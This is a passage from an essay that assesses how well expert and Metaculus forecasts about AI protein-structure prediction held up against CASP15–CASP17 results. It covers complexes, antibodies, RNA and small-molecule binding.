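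AlQuraishi was more doubtful about small molecules that bind to proteins, as most drugs do. Small molecules vary more in their chemistry than proteins, and companies keep much of the data private. He expected DeepMind to make a serious attempt but to solve only parts of the problem. He thought the process by which a protein chain folds was harder still, partly because there was almost no experimental data to test a method against. He considered it a safe subject for academics because he did not foresee DeepMind making "AF2-like progress" on it in less than five years, though he noted that DeepMind had proved him wrong before.

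In their October 2021 overview of CASP14, the CASP organisers Kryshtafovych and colleagues called complexes the next barrier "likely to be surmounted". They had already named complexes in their invitation to CASP14, but that round brought little progress on them. By 2021 they had better reasons for optimism. More accurate models of the separate chains would improve docking, which searches for surfaces that fit together. Deep learning for contacts between chains was still at an early stage and could still improve. Most importantly, Baker's group had reported that a network developed for single proteins could predict complexes directly.

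### Single proteins and complexes

An essay on the forecasting site Metaculus, apparently from late 2021, argued that single-protein prediction could not improve by as much again unless CASP changed what it measured. That proved correct. In the CASP16 overview, Kryshtafovych and colleagues report a small gain in the best models' GDT_TS from 2020 to 2022 and almost none from 2022 to 2024. In 2024, a public server running AlphaFold 2 had the same median score as the AlphaFold 3 server, but the AlphaFold 3 server produced fewer bad models.

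The remaining errors were mostly in large proteins. Of the 21 scored units whose best model fell below 90, 18 came from proteins of at least 500 amino acids. *CASP16 protein monomer structure prediction assessment* reports that predictors found the correct fold for every target. They still had trouble with shortened sequences, irregular local structure and chains that change shape when they bind a partner.

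For complexes, CASP scores how well the contacts between chains in a model match those in the experimental structure. The score combines the share of predicted contacts that are correct with the share of true contacts found. If the real interface and the model each have 50 contacts, and 40 of the model's are correct, both shares are 80% and the score is 0.8.

Kryshtafovych and colleagues call the rise in this score from CASP14 to CASP15 huge and attribute it to AlphaFold methods. The best models improved again at CASP16, to a median of about 0.8 on 40 targets, although somewhat easier targets may explain part of that gain. Nobody has measured how high the score could go before experimental error limits it. The organisers think the limit is probably above 0.8, so predictions of complexes had not yet reached experimental accuracy.

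AlQuraishi was therefore right that complexes would be easier, if "easier" means that a large advance came sooner. CASP has scored complexes as a separate category since 2014, and the advance came in the fifth round of that category, whereas for single proteins it came in the fourteenth round of CASP. Predictors of complexes had the advantage of being able to reuse AlphaFold 2, which was why AlQuraishi expected complexes to be easier.

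The large improvement in 2022 also supports the view that secrecy contributed to the surprise of 2020. DeepMind released AlphaFold 2's code in 2021, and other groups were adapting it to complexes well before CASP15, so the organisers could cite a working example when they made their forecast. Before CASP14, the only evidence available to people outside DeepMind was a few models of coronavirus proteins.

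AlQuraishi also expected X-ray crystallography to benefit from AlphaFold 2 at first and demand for it to fall after three to five years, while cryo-electron microscopy would do better. Between 2020 and 2024, the number of CASP targets from cryo-electron microscopy rose from seven to 49, and the number from crystallography rose from 42 to 48. The growth in cryo-electron microscopy targets fits his forecast, but CASP had also taken on more complexes by 2024, which suit that method. These counts can't show whether demand for crystallography has changed.

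### Antibodies and RNA

Despite progress on other complexes, those between antibodies, the proteins with which the immune system recognises foreign molecules, and their targets remained difficult to predict. Proteins that have long evolved together carry matching mutations, much as touching positions within one chain do, but an antibody and its target have no such shared history. *Evaluating Deep Learning Based Structure Prediction Methods on Antibody-Antigen Complexes* gives this as the reason for AlphaFold 2's lower accuracy on them.

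At CASP16, even the best models were poor for three of the eight targets in this class. The most successful group used a traditional docking program to generate starting positions, then sampled and refined many structures with several versions of AlphaFold.

AlQuraishi had worried that too few structures of complexes were known, but the main difficulty with antibodies seems to be the missing evolutionary signal. He had also suggested that AlphaFold 2 might be more useful for designing protein drugs, such as antibodies, than small-molecule drugs, because protein drugs need less precision. CASP does not test design, but the antibody results give that suggestion little support.

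The organisers were too optimistic about RNA, which can also fold into complicated shapes. They added it to CASP in 2022, hoping that groups could adapt the deep-learning methods that had worked for proteins, but those methods were not effective that year. In 2024, the best deep-learning methods still did no better than traditional ones across 42 targets, and almost all models were poor when no related structure was known.

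Most of the standard pairings between RNA's building blocks were correct, but the unusual pairings that help hold the overall shape together were not. For one target, the closest model contained none of the six unusual pairs found by experiment and included one that did not exist.

The most likely reason is a shortage of examples. The Protein Data Bank released just 116 RNA-only structures in 2024. By comparison, laboratories deposited more than 15,000 structures of all kinds in 2020, according to the Metaculus essay.

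After CASP14, the organisers concluded that they had been wrong to think atomic accuracy would require physics. The CASP16 results for antibodies and RNA also complicate that conclusion. The best groups on antibodies and the best on RNA combined physics-based methods with deep learning, and the organisers listed such combinations among the most promising ways forward. They cautioned that nobody knew how much the traditional methods had contributed to the success with antibodies. Still, the belief that physics was necessary may have been wrong mainly for single proteins, which have plenty of training data.

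### Small molecules and changing shapes

CASP16 tested small-molecule predictions on 228 complexes, in four datasets from two drug companies. The organisers ran AlphaFold 3 for comparison, and it beat every group that entered. Its median error in placing the molecule's atoms was just over 1 Å, but some bad failures raised the mean to nearly 2 Å. Researchers who develop these methods usually count anything within 2.5 Å as a success. The organisers thought a chemist deciding which compound to make next would want about 1 Å, which roughly half of the predictions achieved.

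These were relatively easy cases, because the proteins were well-known drug targets and the Protein Data Bank already held similar complexes for many of them. Kryshtafovych and colleagues cite a separate study in which accuracy fell sharply for new kinds of complex.

Predicting how strongly a molecule binds went much worse. The best set of predictions had a Kendall's τ of 0.42 with experiment, which means that, ignoring ties, it put about 71% of pairs of molecules in the right order. Guessing would get 50%. Giving predictors the experimental structures did not help. Overall, this is close to what AlQuraishi had predicted, a partial solution that works best where there are already data.

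His forecast about the folding process is harder to check, because CASP does not test it. In the nearest category, predictors model the different shapes one molecule can take. At CASP16, the assessors counted partial successes on five of ten targets in this category, but only one of the five involved an accurate model of a previously unknown shape. In another test, predictors had to describe the range of positions taken by a flexible link of six amino acids. None of the 35 submissions came close to matching both kinds of laboratory data.

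The five-year period in AlQuraishi's forecast ended in December 2025. CASP's results don't contradict the forecast, but a method could explain how protein chains fold without doing well in either of these tests.

### The forecast for CASP17

The organisers wrote in the CASP16 overview that progress seemed "to have stalled", but they saw strong grounds for expecting more soon, some of it by CASP17 in 2026. They expected it to come from more training data, better algorithms and combining physics with deep learning. OpenBind, a British project, aims to determine 500,000 structures of proteins bound to small molecules, but this will take five years, so some of the new data could not arrive by CASP17.

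For the new round, CASP (2026) chose categories where deep learning had not yet succeeded. It gave antibodies and other immune proteins their own category, calling them "a major failure area" for current methods. It also disputed claims that deep learning had solved the structures of RNA and DNA, citing CASP16 and a later public contest.

The CASP17 conference took place in Rome at the end of November 2026. In *我国科研团队夺得蛋白质结构预测国际赛事多项第一*, a report for the Chinese news agency Xinhua, Mao and Yang (2026) write that a joint team from Nankai University and the national supercomputing centre in Tianjin came first in several categories, including single proteins, complexes overall and immune complexes. The team's system runs several prediction engines in parallel and selects among the candidate structures, an approach similar to the extensive sampling that helped groups at CASP16.

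The report, based on information from the supercomputing centre, gives rankings but no accuracy scores. A team can come first in a round where nobody improves, so the rankings do not show whether the organisers' forecast was right.

### The Metaculus question about CASP15

On 8 December 2021, Metaculus opened a question on whether a company owned by Alphabet, DeepMind's parent, would win the general category at CASP15. The community forecast, drawn from 127 forecasters, was 90%. The question resolved as No on 13 December 2022.

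The Metaculus essay put the chance of an Alphabet company winning at 40%. Its writer thought one would probably win if it entered, but put the chance of its entering at about 50%, which implies about an 80% chance of winning after entering. The writer reasoned that DeepMind had already gained its publicity from CASP and might prefer to make its next demonstration in drug discovery or protein design.

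DeepMind did not enter CASP15, according to The Decoder's article *CASP15*, but the most successful groups built on AlphaFold. People who expected DeepMind's technology to lead the round were therefore right.

Alphabet couldn't win the contest without entering it, so anyone who gave it a 90% chance of winning should have been at least 90% sure it would enter. The essay's writer had given No a 60% chance and the community had given it 10%, so the result favours the writer by 6 to 1. But the question turned on a company's plans, so the result hardly tests anyone's judgement of the science. Anyone can join Metaculus, so the community's forecasters may not have known much about proteins. It is also unclear whether the community's 90% dates from the question's first days or from October 2022, when the question closed.

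### Errors towards caution and optimism

None of these forecasts was clearly too cautious. The organisers' hopes for RNA were too high, and the Metaculus community was too confident that DeepMind would compete and win. Both forecasts about complexes were right about the direction of progress, but slightly optimistic if they meant the problem would soon be solved for antibodies too.

This is only weak evidence that the field was not habitually too cautious. CASP has tested only five of the scientific forecasts. The Metaculus essay's forecast about single proteins could hardly have been too cautious, because scores were already near their limit. Of the other four, two were about complexes, one about small molecules and one about RNA. If the field underestimated progress three times in ten, four independent forecasts would still all avoid that mistake about 24% of the time. These four were not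 independent, since two concerned the same subject and all depended on how far the methods behind AlphaFold would extend. Most also lacked a date or a score, so they could hardly have been wrong by two years or 13 points, as AlQuraishi's published trend had been.

CASP14 had also just shocked the forecasters. AlQuraishi wrote in December 2020 that a month earlier he would have expected AlphaFold 2 to do poorly at predicting the effects of small changes in a sequence, but was no longer sure. He had become less pessimistic about protein design as well, though he credited that mainly to work by academic groups. His forecasts after CASP14 are therefore weak evidence of how cautious he had been before it.
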